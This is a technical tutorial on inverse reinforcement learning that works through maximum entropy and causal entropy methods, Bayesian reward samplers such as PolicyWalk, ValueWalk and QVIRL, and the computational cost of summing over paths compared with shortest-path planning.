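Suppose a robot can take a detour with a cost of 4 or drive through a ford. Half the time the ford is passable and the cost is 1, and half the time the robot gets stuck and the cost is 100. The detour has a weight of exp(−4), or 0.018. A successful crossing has a weight of ½ exp(−1), or 0.184, and a failed one has a weight of almost zero. The formula therefore gives a successful crossing a probability of 0.91, although no policy can make it happen more than half the time. The ford has an expected cost of 50.5, so the detour is the better choice.

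In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain the error with a similar example, simplified from Ziebart's thesis. Moving a transition probability of one half into the exponent turns it into a penalty of log 2, as if the agent could choose the outcome by accepting that penalty. The tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) finds the same error in a related derivation and corrects it by holding the transition probabilities at their true values while only the policy changes.

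This also distorts the learned costs. The plain formula gives little weight to the risk of getting stuck, so an expert who always takes the detour appears to strongly dislike something about the ford. The learner may then assign a high cost to shallow water on maps where it is safe.

*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) repairs the method by changing which entropy it maximises. The entropy of a whole path comes partly from the random transitions and partly from the agent's choices. Maximising the total gives credit for actions with uncertain results, which the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes as a "bonus entropy". Causal entropy leaves out the part from transitions. It adds up the uncertainty of each action given only the states and actions up to that moment, since an agent cannot base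 a choice on an outcome it has not yet seen.

The solution follows from a pair of recursive equations, the soft Bellman equations. In terms of costs, and without discounting, they are

Q(s, a) = cost(s, a) + expected V(next state)

V(s) = −log [sum over actions of exp(−Q(s, a))]

with V = 0 at the goal. The probability of action a in state s is exp(V(s) − Q(s, a)). Here Q is the cost of taking an action and continuing from there, and V is a soft minimum over the actions. Solving the equations by repeated sweeps is soft value iteration. Replacing the soft minimum with an ordinary minimum gives standard value iteration, the textbook method for finding an optimal policy.

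Soft value iteration repairs the 2008 backward pass by taking the logarithm before averaging over the possible next states, so it averages −log Z instead of Z. At the ford, this raises the effective cost from −log(½ exp(−1) + ½ exp(−100)), or 1.7, to 50.5, and the probability of choosing the ford falls from 0.91 to about 6 × 10⁻²¹. When every action has a single outcome, there is nothing to average, so the two passes agree and V at the start equals −log Z.

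The outer loop stays the same. After soft value iteration, a forward pass with the true transition probabilities gives the expected counts, and the gradient is still the demonstrated counts minus the expected counts. Gleave and Toyer also show that, with enough data, the procedure is equivalent to maximum likelihood, so any differentiable cost function, such as a neural network, can replace the weighted sum. Feature counts are no longer guaranteed to match if the cost function is nonlinear, but Gleave and Toyer report that this seems to work well in practice.

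In the 2010 paper, Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on a simulated helicopter with random disturbances. The demonstrations were five deliberately noisy attempts to hover, each 100 steps long. The states were continuous, but V is quadratic when the dynamics are linear, the noise is Gaussian and the costs are quadratic, so a few matrix operations replace the sum over actions. The controller from Maximum Margin Planning performed poorly on the true cost function, because no cost function yields an optimal flight with the same feature counts as such flawed demonstrations. The causal entropy controller did at least as well as the demonstrations, which the theory guarantees for quadratic costs. The test suits the probabilistic method, though, because the noise in the demonstrations came from randomly disturbing an optimal controller.

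Published work still contains mistakes about random transitions. *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, calls their 2008 treatment approximate and gives a new recursion, but the printed equation has Z where log Z belongs. In the three-path example, the equation as printed gives a Z of 0.55 at the gate instead of 0.075. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) corrects a claim in the literature that the causal solution has the simple exponential form even when transitions are random. The correct formula uses the soft Q-values in place of the rewards.

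### Exact sums for the 2008 model

In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) keep the 2008 formula but derive it without the two assumptions. They derive it as the distribution over paths that is closest to the MDP's own random dynamics among those that match the demonstrated feature counts. They also prove that neither the 2008 algorithm nor its 2010 revision always computes the expected feature counts of this distribution. Ziebart confirmed in correspondence that the algorithms are approximate.

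Their counterexample is an MDP in which every action leads to every state with equal probability. The published algorithms run the forward pass with the true transition probabilities, so they return equal visits for all states, whatever the costs. The formula instead gives more visits to lower-cost states. With two states whose costs differ by 1.1, it gives the lower-cost one about three quarters of the visits.

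The published algorithms get the formula wrong for this MDP, but they correctly treat where an agent lands as outside its control. Snoswell and colleagues compute the 2008 model exactly, including its assumption about random outcomes. Causal entropy is the better choice when outcomes are random and the expert cannot control them.

The exact algorithm computes two sums for each state. The forward sum is the total weight of all partial paths from the start to that state, and the backward sum is the total weight of all continuations from it. Their product divided by Z is the probability of passing through the state at a given step. At the junction in the three-path example, the forward sum is 0.1353 and the backward sum is 0.503, so the probability is again 0.910. When transitions are random, both sums include the transition probabilities, so the visit probabilities agree with the formula.

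When demonstrations differ in length, the basic version needs a separate set of backward sums for each path length up to the longest, L, so its work grows with L². Snoswell and colleagues make it grow only linearly with L by padding the demonstrations. They add an artificial state that has zero reward and can be entered from any state but never left, then extend every shorter demonstration with steps in that state until all have length L. A single set of backward sums then covers all lengths without changing Z or the gradient. Padding made learning from 10 paths about 10 times faster on a grid of 16 cells and about 100 times faster on a grid of 64.

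They compared accuracy on FrozenLake, a 16-cell grid on which the agent often slips in an unintended direction. The error is the true value lost by following the policy that is optimal under the learned reward, summed over all states. With 50 demonstrations, the exact algorithm's error averaged 55, compared with 634 for the 2008 algorithm and 597 for its revision. The demonstrations also had a much higher log-likelihood under the exact algorithm's rewards, at −133 compared with −336 and −365.

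These are large gains, but the comparison does not include maximum causal entropy, the obvious alternative on a slippery grid. Another result also suggests that the assumption about luck matters. The optimal policy reaches the goal in only about 82% of episodes, and the exact algorithm's error levelled off above zero. When Snoswell and colleagues removed the failed episodes from the demonstrations, the error fell to zero. Demonstrations without failures look like those of an unusually lucky agent, which is the kind of agent the formula describes.

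They also trained on taxi trips in Porto, using a road network of 292,604 states and 594,933 actions. After filtering, they had 13,551 trips for training and 5,808 for testing. Training one model took about 8 hours on a 24-core workstation, so the exact sum is feasible on a network of this size. The exact algorithm predicted routes better than the shortest path did. The 2008 algorithm did far worse than either, about as well as random weights.

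This last result is hard to interpret. Transitions in the Porto network are deterministic, so the counterexample does not apply, and the original study in Pittsburgh found maximum entropy learning better than every alternative it tested. The cause may be the fixed horizon, the reused action probabilities, or the set of paths in the sum, since the Pittsburgh study did not sum over all paths.

### The Pittsburgh taxi study

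Ziebart and colleagues recorded more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving by 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks. They matched the GPS traces to the road network and cut them into about 13,000 trips. About 30% were too short, circular or noisy to use. They trained on 20% of the rest, roughly 1,850 trips, and tested on the other 80%, which was 7,403 trips.

Each segment of the network had 22 features describing road type, speed, number of lanes and type of turn. The destination of a trip was a state with no further cost. The same weights applied to all drivers and destinations.

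Each model predicted the route of each test trip from its start and end. The first column below gives the average share of the distance on which the predicted and actual routes agreed, and the second gives the share of trips with at least 90% agreement. The third gives the average log probability of the actual route, for the models that assign probabilities to routes.

| Model | Distance matched | Trips with 90% match | Log probability |
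|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum Margin Planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, lowest-cost path | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum entropy was significantly better than the others on every measure. The difference in log probability means that it assigned the actual routes, on a geometric average, about 2.9 times the probability that the action-based model did.

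The action-based model comes from Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method. In it, the probability of each turn depends on the cost of the best route after that turn. Ziebart and colleagues criticise how it treats branching. If three routes are equally good but two of them share their first turn, the model gives the separate route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, whereas maximum entropy gives each of the three a third. The probabilities can also differ on the return trip, because the routes branch in different places. In the three-path example, the action-based model raises the probability of A from 0.090 to 0.119.

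With lowest-cost routes, maximum entropy matched 3.5 percentage points more of the distance than margin learning did. The action-based weights matched 2.45 points more than margin learning, about 70% of that advantage, even though the action-based model's inner problem needs only the costs of best routes. This suggests that allowing for imperfect drivers mattered more than summing over every path. However, the action-based objective is not convex, so training can end in a poor local optimum.

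The maximum entropy model in the table did not sum over every path either, only over the restricted class of reasonably good paths used in training. Fixing the class in advance keeps the objective convex, but gives every route outside it a probability of zero. Ziebart and colleagues give no rule for choosing the class and no results for training without it, so their study does not show how well the full sum would have performed. They also do not say whether they used the restricted class to compute the test probabilities. If they did, part of the model's advantage in log probability could come from having fewer competing routes.

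The same group later added the time of day, accidents, construction and congestion to the model, which raised the matched distance to 82.6% and the share of trips with a 90% match to 61.0%. This better information about the roads improved the results more than switching from margin to maximum entropy learning had.

A distribution over paths also answers questions that a single best path cannot. For example, after seeing a taxi drive from A to B, the model can rank possible destinations by

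(Z from B to the destination / Z from A to the destination) × prior probability of the destination

A destination gets a low score if paths to it are unlikely to pass through B. The same backward pass computes both values of Z.

### Underflow, short horizons and checking the code

The most common numerical failure is underflow, which comes from floating-point arithmetic rather than the model. A path with a total reward of −1,000 has a weight of exp(−1,000), about 10⁻⁴³⁴, but the smallest positive number in standard double precision is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴. Any path with a total reward below about −745 therefore gets a weight of zero. If this happens to every path from a state, Z is zero there, and computing the action probabilities means dividing zero by zero. Large positive rewards can cause overflow instead.

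The remedy is to store V, which is −log Z, and never Z itself. To compute a soft minimum, the program first finds the lowest Q-value, m, and subtracts it from the others:

V = m − log [sum over actions of exp(−(Q − m))]

The largest term in the sum is now exactly 1. For two actions with costs of 1,000 and 1,001, the sum is 1 + exp(−1), or 1.37, and V is 999.69. Terms may still underflow, but only if they are negligible next to the best action's term. Snoswell and colleagues recommend this log-sum-exp transform for any implementation.

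Too short a horizon is harder to notice because it produces no error message. If the backward pass in the three-path example makes only one sweep, it counts only path A from the gate, since B and C need two moves. A then has a probability of 1, the gradient is zero and learning stops at the starting weights. The horizon must be at least as long as the longest demonstration, and it should be longer if slower routes are plausible. One can check the horizon by doubling it and seeing whether the expected counts change. If they keep growing with further doubling, the map may contain loops whose penalties are too small for the sum to converge.

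With discounting, the horizon can be unlimited. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) cites Bloem and Bambos's 2014 proof that soft value iteration is then a contraction, meaning that each sweep shrinks the distance to the solution by at least a fixed factor. With a discount factor of 0.99, reducing the error a thousandfold takes at most about 690 sweeps.

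Finally, a useful check is to compare the program's results with a full list of paths on a graph small enough to write out. The three-path example should give a Z of 0.0748 and expected counts of (2.49, 0.94). A second check changes one weight slightly and recomputes the objective. Raising the grass weight from 1 to 1.01 lowers the objective by 0.0248, close to the 0.0249 that the gradient predicts. But this graph has no loops or random outcomes, so the 2008 algorithm would pass both checks. The tests also need a loop, to catch errors in the horizon, and an action with random outcomes, like driving through the ford, to show whether the code averages Z or its logarithm.

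## Sampling a posterior over rewards

Margin and maximum entropy learning each return a single vector of weights. The Bayesian method of Ramachandran and Amir returns a large sample of reward functions, with more plausible ones appearing more often. If these functions assign different rewards to a marsh that no demonstration came near, the robot can treat the marsh with caution or ask for another demonstration.

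### The prior and the likelihood

The prior is the probability of each reward function before the learner has seen any demonstrations. The simplest prior is uniform between two bounds. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Gaussian or Laplacian prior if most states have negligible rewards, and a beta distribution with peaks at both ends if a few goal states have high rewards and the rest low ones. A prior can also include knowledge about the task. For simulated adventure games, they used an Ising prior, a model from the physics of magnetism that couples the rewards of neighbouring states. It did significantly better than uninformed priors.

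The likelihood is the probability of the demonstrated actions under a candidate reward function. In terms of costs, the expert takes action a in state s with probability

P(a | s) = exp(−αQ*(s, a)) / sum over all actions b of exp(−αQ*(s, b))

where Q*(s, a) is the cost of taking action a and acting optimally afterwards, and α measures how reliably the expert picks good actions. If the expert follows the same policy throughout, the probabilities of the separate actions multiply. The posterior is proportional to the prior times this product.

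Q* uses an ordinary minimum, unlike the soft values of maximum causal entropy. In this model, the expert can make a mistake at any step but evaluates each choice as if it will make no mistakes afterward.

### One proposal at a time

Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, is a Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) method. It walks randomly through the possible reward functions, and its rule for accepting moves makes it visit each region in proportion to the region's posterior probability.

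1. Pick a starting point on a grid of reward vectors and compute its optimal policy.
2. Pick a neighbouring grid point at random as the proposal.
3. Compute the value of every action under the proposed rewards, assuming that the agent follows the old policy afterwards.
4. If some action beats the policy's own choice, repair the policy with policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and switching to better actions. Start from the old policy, since the new one is usually only slightly different.
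5. Divide the proposal's prior times likelihood by the current point's.
6. Move to the proposal if this ratio is at least 1. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the ratio, or stay and count the current point again.
7. Return to step 2.

In this version of the three-path example, B and C share their first 2 metres of grass. α is 1, the prior is flat, the grid spacing is 0.5 and the current weights are (1, 1). From the gate, the road costs 5 and the best route over grass costs 3, so the demonstrated action has a probability of 0.119.

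The first proposal is (1.5, 1). The best route over grass now costs 4.5, which is still less than the road, and C remains the better choice at the junction. The old policy passes the check, so the sampler does not have to plan again. The demonstrated action's probability rises to 0.378 and the ratio is 3.2, so the sampler moves to the proposal.

The next proposal is (1.5, 0.5). At the junction, the road now costs 1 and the grass 1.5, so the old policy fails the check. One round of policy iteration switches to the road at both the junction and the gate. From the gate, the road costs 2.5 and the best route over grass costs 4, which gives a probability of 0.818 and a ratio of 2.2, so the sampler moves again. If the second proposal had been to return to (1, 1), the ratio would have been 0.32, and the sampler would have gone back about one time in three.

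Once there are enough samples, the learner can average them to estimate the posterior mean reward. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the optimal policy for the posterior mean has the lowest expected loss over the posterior, so choosing the robot's behaviour takes only one more planning run.

### Three normalising constants

Readers can easily confuse three sums here, and the sums differ enormously in cost.

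The denominator of the likelihood is a sum over the actions in a single state, which takes almost no computation once the action values are known. It depends on the reward function, so the acceptance ratio must include it. Ramachandran and Amir hide this dependence by folding the sums into one constant when they write the likelihood of a whole set of demonstrations. Choi and Kim write the sums out in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), as do Bajgar, Abate and colleagues in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Leaving them out would make the inference wrong. Path A costs 5 under both (1, 1) and (2, 1), so the numerator is the same for both weights, but the full formula gives the demonstrated action a probability of 0.12 under the first and 0.73 under the second. The numerator alone would also be higher for weights of zero than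 for any positive weights.

The posterior's normalizing constant sums prior times likelihood over every possible reward function. Nobody can compute it for a realistic problem, but it is the same for the proposed and current reward functions, so it cancels in the acceptance ratio. The transition probabilities of the demonstrated steps cancel for the same reason.

This likelihood sums over actions and does not include the partition function Z, which sums over paths. At the gate, the sum over actions has two terms and equals 0.0565, while Z covers three paths and equals 0.0748. Because it did not need Z, the action-based model in the taxi study could work from the costs of best routes.

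### A budget for the sampler

Sampling therefore takes roughly as much computation as solving the planning problem once for every proposal. Each solution must give a value for every action in each demonstrated state, including the actions the expert rejected, whereas the margin method needs only one path. At the gate, for example, the sampler needs the value of the best route over grass as well as the value of the road.

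The table gives a rough comparison of 100 margin updates with 10,000 proposals on the same map, measured in full solutions of the map. We assume that finding one path takes as long as solving the whole map, which favours the sampler. For warm starts, we assume that checking the old policy takes 5% as long as a full solution, that the policy changes in one proposal out of five, and that each repair takes 30% as long as a full solution. The average proposal then takes 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.11 times as long as a full solution.

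| | One demonstration | 50 demonstrations, one destination | 50 demonstrations, 50 destinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin method | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Sampler, solving from scratch | 10,000 | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| Sampler with warm starts | 1,100 | 1,100 | 55,000 |

With one demonstration, warm starts cut the sampler's disadvantage from a factor of 100 to 11. In the middle column, where 50 demonstrations share a destination, the sampler with warm starts needs less computation than the margin method under these assumptions. The margin method must plan separately for each demonstration because each has its own loss, while the sampler gets the action values for all 50 from one solution.

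The assumption of 10,000 proposals is probably the weakest. Each move changes the rewards only slightly, so successive samples are nearly identical. Bajgar and colleagues drew a million PolicyWalk samples for a grid of only nine states. At 0.11 solutions each, a million proposals would require 110,000 solutions.

### What the original paper proves and tests

Ramachandran and Amir prove that PolicyWalk mixes rapidly in one special case. When there are N states, the prior is uniform and rewards are no larger than a constant divided by N, its sampling distribution comes within ε of the posterior in O(N² log 1/ε) steps. For 1,000 states, N² is a million, and every step includes the planning work described above.

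They argue that the limit on rewards is harmless because one can rescale the mean reward afterwards without changing the optimal policy. But the limit does change the posterior. Smaller rewards bring the action values closer together, so unless α grows to compensate, the likelihood hardly distinguishes between reward functions. In the proof, the log-likelihood can vary only by a fixed amount however large the map is, so the posterior never differs from the uniform prior by more than a constant factor. If the rewards keep a fixed size, the bound includes a factor that grows exponentially with N. With α = 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards of up to 1, this factor is already e⁴⁰⁰ for ten states. The sampler may mix much faster than the bound, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee when the demonstrations are informative. (The proof also drops the sums over actions, though restoring them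 would change only its constants.)

The experiments used random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of simulated expert. One had stopped learning shortly before reaching the optimal policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. PolicyWalk recovered the rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm from 2000, and its policies lost less value. On an MDP with 16 states, the sampled rewards also closely matched the set of generated rewards that had led to the same behaviour. The paper gives no sample counts or running times, so readers cannot tell from it how much computation the larger runs needed. Five years later, Michini and How, in *Improving the efficiency of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, wrote that the algorithm's inefficiencies "prohibit its use for even moderate problem sizes".

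### Settling for the most probable reward

Choi and Kim replace sampling with a gradient search for the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the reward function with the highest posterior probability. Each update still requires an optimal policy, but the search needs far fewer updates than a sampler needs proposals. The method also stores every policy it finds, with the linear inequalities that describe the rewards for which that policy is optimal. If new rewards satisfy a stored set of inequalities, the method reuses that policy and its gradient, which made it 1.5 to 4.2 times faster.

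They compared the two approaches on gridworlds of 576 and 1,024 states, with 10 demonstrations of 50 steps each. On the smaller grid, the sampler took much longer to converge, and the gap grew when they raised the number of reward weights from 36 to 144. They report no sampler results for the largest reward functions, which had one weight per state.

Choi and Kim's claim that the MAP estimate is consistently better than the posterior mean holds in their results only for the Gaussian prior from which they drew the true weights. With that prior, the MAP estimate had more accurate weights and better policies in all four comparisons. With a uniform prior, its weights were less accurate in all four, and its policy was worse in one.

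Their argument against the mean uses an example in which five states form a row, with a reward of 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left otherwise, and the other returns to the left end. The expert always tries to go right. Even with a prior centred on the true rewards, the posterior mean makes it optimal for an agent at the left end to stay there. This can happen because the likelihood allows for mistakes, so the posterior includes reward functions under which some of the expert's actions were wrong. Averaging over these can give a mean reward whose optimal policy differs from the expert's. Ramachandran and Amir's theorem still holds, because it concerns the average loss over the posterior.

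MAP estimation gives the learner one reward function, possibly only a local optimum, instead of a posterior, so it provides no measure of uncertainty. Choi and Kim also show that, with suitable likelihoods, maximum entropy learning and Maximum Margin Planning without its loss are MAP estimates too. Their method therefore lacks the posterior that distinguished Bayesian learning from those approaches.

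### Working backwards from values

Computing Q* from rewards requires planning, but computing rewards from Q* is simple. In terms of costs, and without discounting,

cost(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − expected value of [minimum over b of Q*(next state, b)]

If going over the grass from the gate has a Q* of 3 and the best action at the junction has a Q* of 1, we can calculate without a planner that the penalty for crossing the first stretch of grass is 3 − 1 = 2.

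Bajgar and colleagues use this in ValueWalk, which proposes action values instead of rewards. It derives the rewards from them to evaluate the prior and uses the values directly in the likelihood. A determinant corrects for the change of variables, although leaving it out made little difference in practice. The calculation is also differentiable, so ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which follows the posterior's gradient to make larger moves that the sampler still usually accepts.

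They also made an HMC version of PolicyWalk to separate the effects of the two improvements. The table shows how many seconds each sampler needed per effective sample. The effective sample count discounts correlated samples.

| Sampler | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with HMC | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

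On the largest grid, HMC makes sampling about 13 times faster, and working with values makes it a further 24 times faster. A thousand effective samples would take PolicyWalk 68 hours and ValueWalk 13 minutes. On the nine-state grid, statistical tests found no significant difference between the two posteriors.

ValueWalk works best when the reward has as many free parameters as the action values do. An arbitrary set of action values may imply a penalty for grass of 0.75 per metre in one place and 1.5 in another, which no single weight for grass can reproduce. ValueWalk is still slow on larger problems. On three simulated control tasks with continuous states, including landing a spacecraft, training took 2 to 19 hours with small neural networks.

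### Fitting a distribution instead of sampling

Variational inference replaces the random walk with optimisation. The learner chooses a family of distributions, usually Gaussian, and adjusts its parameters to match the posterior as closely as possible. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) introduced this approach with a method called AVRIL. One neural network outputs a mean and a variance for the reward, and another outputs action values. AVRIL trains both networks together to predict the expert's actions while keeping the reward distribution close to the prior. A further term, weighted by λ, penalises the networks if the action values imply rewards that are unlikely under the reward distribution.

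AVRIL has no inner planning problem to solve, and on the control tasks it took 1 to 5 minutes where ValueWalk took hours. However, one set of action values corresponds to one reward function, so it cannot represent a distribution over rewards. Chan and van der Schaar themselves call the joint optimisation "theoretically suspect". In tests by Bajgar and colleagues, AVRIL needed more demonstrations than ValueWalk to reach expert level, and on the nine-state grid its posterior was so narrow that the true rewards of the goal and the obstacle were extremely unlikely under it.

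*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar et al., 2026) combines the two ideas. Its method, QVIRL, fits a Gaussian distribution to the action values, including their correlations, and derives the reward distribution from it. This derivation requires an approximation because the maximum of several Gaussian variables is not Gaussian. The likelihood also has to be approximated.

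QVIRL was tested on 100 random gridworlds of 64 states, with five demonstrations of five steps each and ValueWalk as the reference. A well-calibrated 90% interval should contain the true reward in 90% of states. QVIRL's intervals did so in 90%, ValueWalk's in 89% and AVRIL's in only 52%, even though AVRIL had access to the transition probabilities and a tuned λ. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy 100, policies based on the mean reward scored 75 for ValueWalk, 71 for QVIRL and −22 for AVRIL.

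QVIRL was less successful at using its uncertainty to avoid bad outcomes. When Bajgar and colleagues optimised the policy for the worst tenth of the posterior, the average return in those cases rose only from 49.0 to 49.7, well within the margin of error, while the expected return over the whole posterior fell from 106 to 90. The uncertainty was more useful for choosing which demonstration to request next. On the gridworlds, requests chosen this way worked nearly as well with QVIRL as with ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after 10 requests.

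QVIRL also learned two Atari games from screen images, with 20 demonstrations per game. It scored 19.7 on Pong and 701 on Space Invaders. IQ-Learn, a strong method that gives no posterior, scored 20.0 and 740. These results show that QVIRL scales, but not that its posterior is accurate on these games, because there was no reference sampler to compare it with. On continuous problems, QVIRL needs a hand-chosen weight on the prior term, so the width of its posterior depends partly on that choice.

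### Rankings instead of plans

Another way to avoid planning is to change the evidence. If a person ranks the demonstrations, the likelihood needs only the total cost of each one:

P(path i is better than path j) = exp(−β cost of i) / [exp(−β cost of i) + exp(−β cost of j)]

where β measures the reliability of the rankings. If someone prefers A to C in the three-path example, with β = 1, this preference has a probability of 0.12 under weights of (1, 1) and 0.73 under (2, 1). The learner never has to find the best path, or even know that B exists.

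In *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019), Brown and Niekum report drawing tens of thousands of reward functions in minutes on a consumer laptop, for problems where solving a single MDP could take hours or days. In a follow-up, *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020), Brown and colleagues drew 200,000 samples and tested the method on five Atari games. It did better on three of them than T-REX, which finds a single reward function from the same kind of rankings.

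The method needs someone to rank the demonstrations, and it learns little if they are all equally good. It removes planning only from the inference, so the robot must still solve the planning problem at least once afterward to get a policy for the learned reward.

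## Comparing the work of a shortest path with that of a sum over all paths

A Bellman backup computes a state's value from the values of the states one move away. A margin learner can plan with hard backups, which take the minimum over actions. Maximum entropy learning uses soft backups, which take the soft minimum instead.

In the three-path example, with weights of (1, 1), the moves from the junction where B and C split have Q-values of 2 and 1. The hard backup gives the junction a value of 1 and the gate a value of 3, while the soft backup gives them 0.69 and 2.59. Both backups use the same four moves, but the soft one also needs an exponential per move and a logarithm per state, which slows it by a constant factor. Afterwards, the planner only follows the best actions from the start, while maximum entropy learning needs a forward pass, which roughly doubles the computation.

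Programmers know the same correspondence from graph problems. The cp-algorithms tutorial *Number of paths of fixed length / Shortest paths of fixed length* solves both problems with the same matrix method. It counts paths by ordinary matrix multiplication, which multiplies along each path and adds across paths. To find shortest paths, it adds along each path instead and takes the minimum across paths.

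Neither family has much of a computational advantage on a small problem. A 10-by-10 grid with moves to all neighbouring cells has 684 moves, so 50 sweeps take 34,200 updates, which a computer finishes in milliseconds with either backup. The two families also take similar amounts of computation when actions have random outcomes, because a margin learner then needs an MDP solver such as value iteration, which sweeps over the states just as soft value iteration does.

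### What a planner can skip

The difference in work appears on large deterministic maps. Dijkstra's algorithm keeps a queue of states, ordered by the lowest cost found so far to reach each one. It repeatedly removes the state with the lowest cost and tries the moves from it. If no move has a negative cost, a state's cost is final once the state is removed, so the algorithm handles each state at most once and can stop when it removes the goal.

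A* instead orders the queue by the cost of reaching a state plus a lower bound on the remaining cost to the goal. If this total exceeds the cost of the best path, the state cannot lie on a better one, and A* never tries the moves from it.

How much this saves depends on the lower bound. The table shows roughly how many cells a search may have to open to reach a goal 300 moves from the start along a row, on a map of 1,000 by 1,000 cells with no obstacles, where every move has the same weight.

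| Lower bound on the remaining cost | Cells opened |
|---|---|
| Zero (Dijkstra's algorithm) | 360,000 |
| Half the true cost | 120,000 |
| The true cost | 45,000 |

Breaking ties in favour of cells near the goal cuts the last figure to about 300 when the bound is the true cost.

Learned cost maps tend to weaken the lower bound that guides A*. A common choice of bound is the number of remaining moves times the lowest cost per move on the map, so a single strip of road with half the cost of open ground halves the bound everywhere. Loss-augmented planning lowers it further, because subtracting the loss can leave some moves with very low costs. Ratliff and colleagues require strictly positive costs so that a usable lower bound exists. As the lowest cost approaches zero, so does the bound, and A* turns into Dijkstra's algorithm.

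An exact sum must include every path, and the paths that a planner ignores may even make up most of the total. For example, the road from the gate could open, after 5 metres, onto a maze with a thousand lanes to the shed, each adding a cost of 1. A* would find path C at a cost of 3 and never enter the maze. Each path through the maze costs 6 and has a weight of exp(−6), or 0.0025, about a twentieth of C's. But the thousand paths together weigh 2.48, against 0.068 for B and C, so the maximum entropy model assigns 97% of the probability to paths through the maze. Deciding whether paths can be left out of the sum therefore requires knowing their number as well as their costs.

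### Counting updates on a million cells

A map of 1,000 by 1,000 cells with up to eight moves per cell has just under 8 million moves. A horizon of 2,000 moves is reasonable if demonstrations may wind around obstacles. The backward pass then updates each of the map's moves 2,000 times.

| Computation | Moves examined |
|---|---|
| Backward and forward passes, 2,000 steps each | 32 billion |
| Backward pass alone | 16 billion |
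| Dijkstra's algorithm over the whole map | 8 million |
| Dijkstra's algorithm, stopping at a goal 300 moves away | 2.9 million |
| A* with the true cost as its bound | at most 0.36 million |

The figures for the planners don't include the work of maintaining the queue. The queue is usually a binary heap, which has about 20 levels when it holds a million cells. Even if every move examined also changed the queue, Dijkstra's algorithm would need fewer than 200 million steps. At 100 million steps a second, it would take under 2 seconds, while the two passes would take over 5 minutes. 100 rounds of the outer loop would take about 3 minutes with Dijkstra's algorithm and about 9 hours with the two passes.

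Those figures are for one demonstration. With 50 demonstrations that end at the same goal, the margin learner runs 50 searches, while the maximum entropy learner needs only one backward and one forward pass because it can start the forward pass from all 50 places at once. Sweeps also suit graphics processors, which can update thousands of cells at the same time, whereas a search with a priority queue processes states one at a time. On a map without loops, both methods can process the states in order and examine each move once per pass, so the planner's only remaining advantage is that it can skip states.

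### Replacing the sweeps with a linear system

The count of 16 billion is also unfair because most of the sweeps repeat nearly the same arithmetic. If moves are deterministic and the robot stops at the goal, the sweeps, if they converge, approach values of Z(s) that satisfy the backward pass's equation in every state. Each state's Z is a weighted sum of its neighbours' values, so there is one linear equation per state, and on the grid each equation involves at most nine cells. A standard sparse solver can solve these equations without a horizon. The forward pass leads to the transposed system, so a solver that factorises the matrix can use the same factors for both passes.

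Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, arrived at such equations from control theory. In his model, a state moves at random unless a controller intervenes. The controller may choose any probabilities for the next state, as long as it uses only moves that the random walk could make. It pays a cost q for each state it passes through, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its chosen probabilities and those of the random walk, which measures how far it has pushed the system off its natural course. The optimal cost v then satisfies

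v(s) = q(s) − log [sum over next states of p(next state) × exp(−v(next state))]

where p is the random walk's probability. Substituting z = exp(−v) makes the equation linear. If the random walk picks each of eight neighbours with a probability of 1/8, the equation is the soft backup with a cost per move of c = q + ln 8.

Todorov claims that his method computes shortest paths faster than Dijkstra's algorithm, since it takes time proportional to n on a sparse graph with n states and Dijkstra's takes time proportional to n log n. If that were true of long maps, the sum over paths would be faster to compute than the shortest path. His estimate assumes that the number of passes over the matrix does not grow with the size of the map, and he supports it with simulations on randomly generated MDPs.

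Grids behave differently, because the goal's influence spreads by only one cell per pass. Todorov starts from z = 1 everywhere, so after 100 passes, cells in open ground more than 100 moves from the goal still have identical values, and the policy there is uniformly random. The usual error measure, the largest error in any cell, is a poor guide to this. With c = 3, each pass shrinks that error to at most 40% of its previous size, so it falls below a millionth after 16 passes. But the true Z of a cell 100 moves away is less than 10⁻³⁹, so an error of a millionth can be far larger than the value itself. A cell 999 moves away needs at least 999 passes before the goal affects its value, while the logarithm in Dijkstra's running time is only about 20.

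Direct elimination avoids the sweeps, but the number of operations depends on the order in which it removes the cells. Going row by row takes on the order of 10¹² operations on this map, far more than the sweeps take. The best orderings for grids take a constant times n^1.5 operations, and n^1.5 is 10⁹ here. Another option is to update cells in place, starting with those nearest the goal. The first sweep then gives every cell a value, and later sweeps add the paths that turn back. The linear form can therefore remove most of the 2,000 sweeps, but the system still includes every cell, even those that A* would never open.

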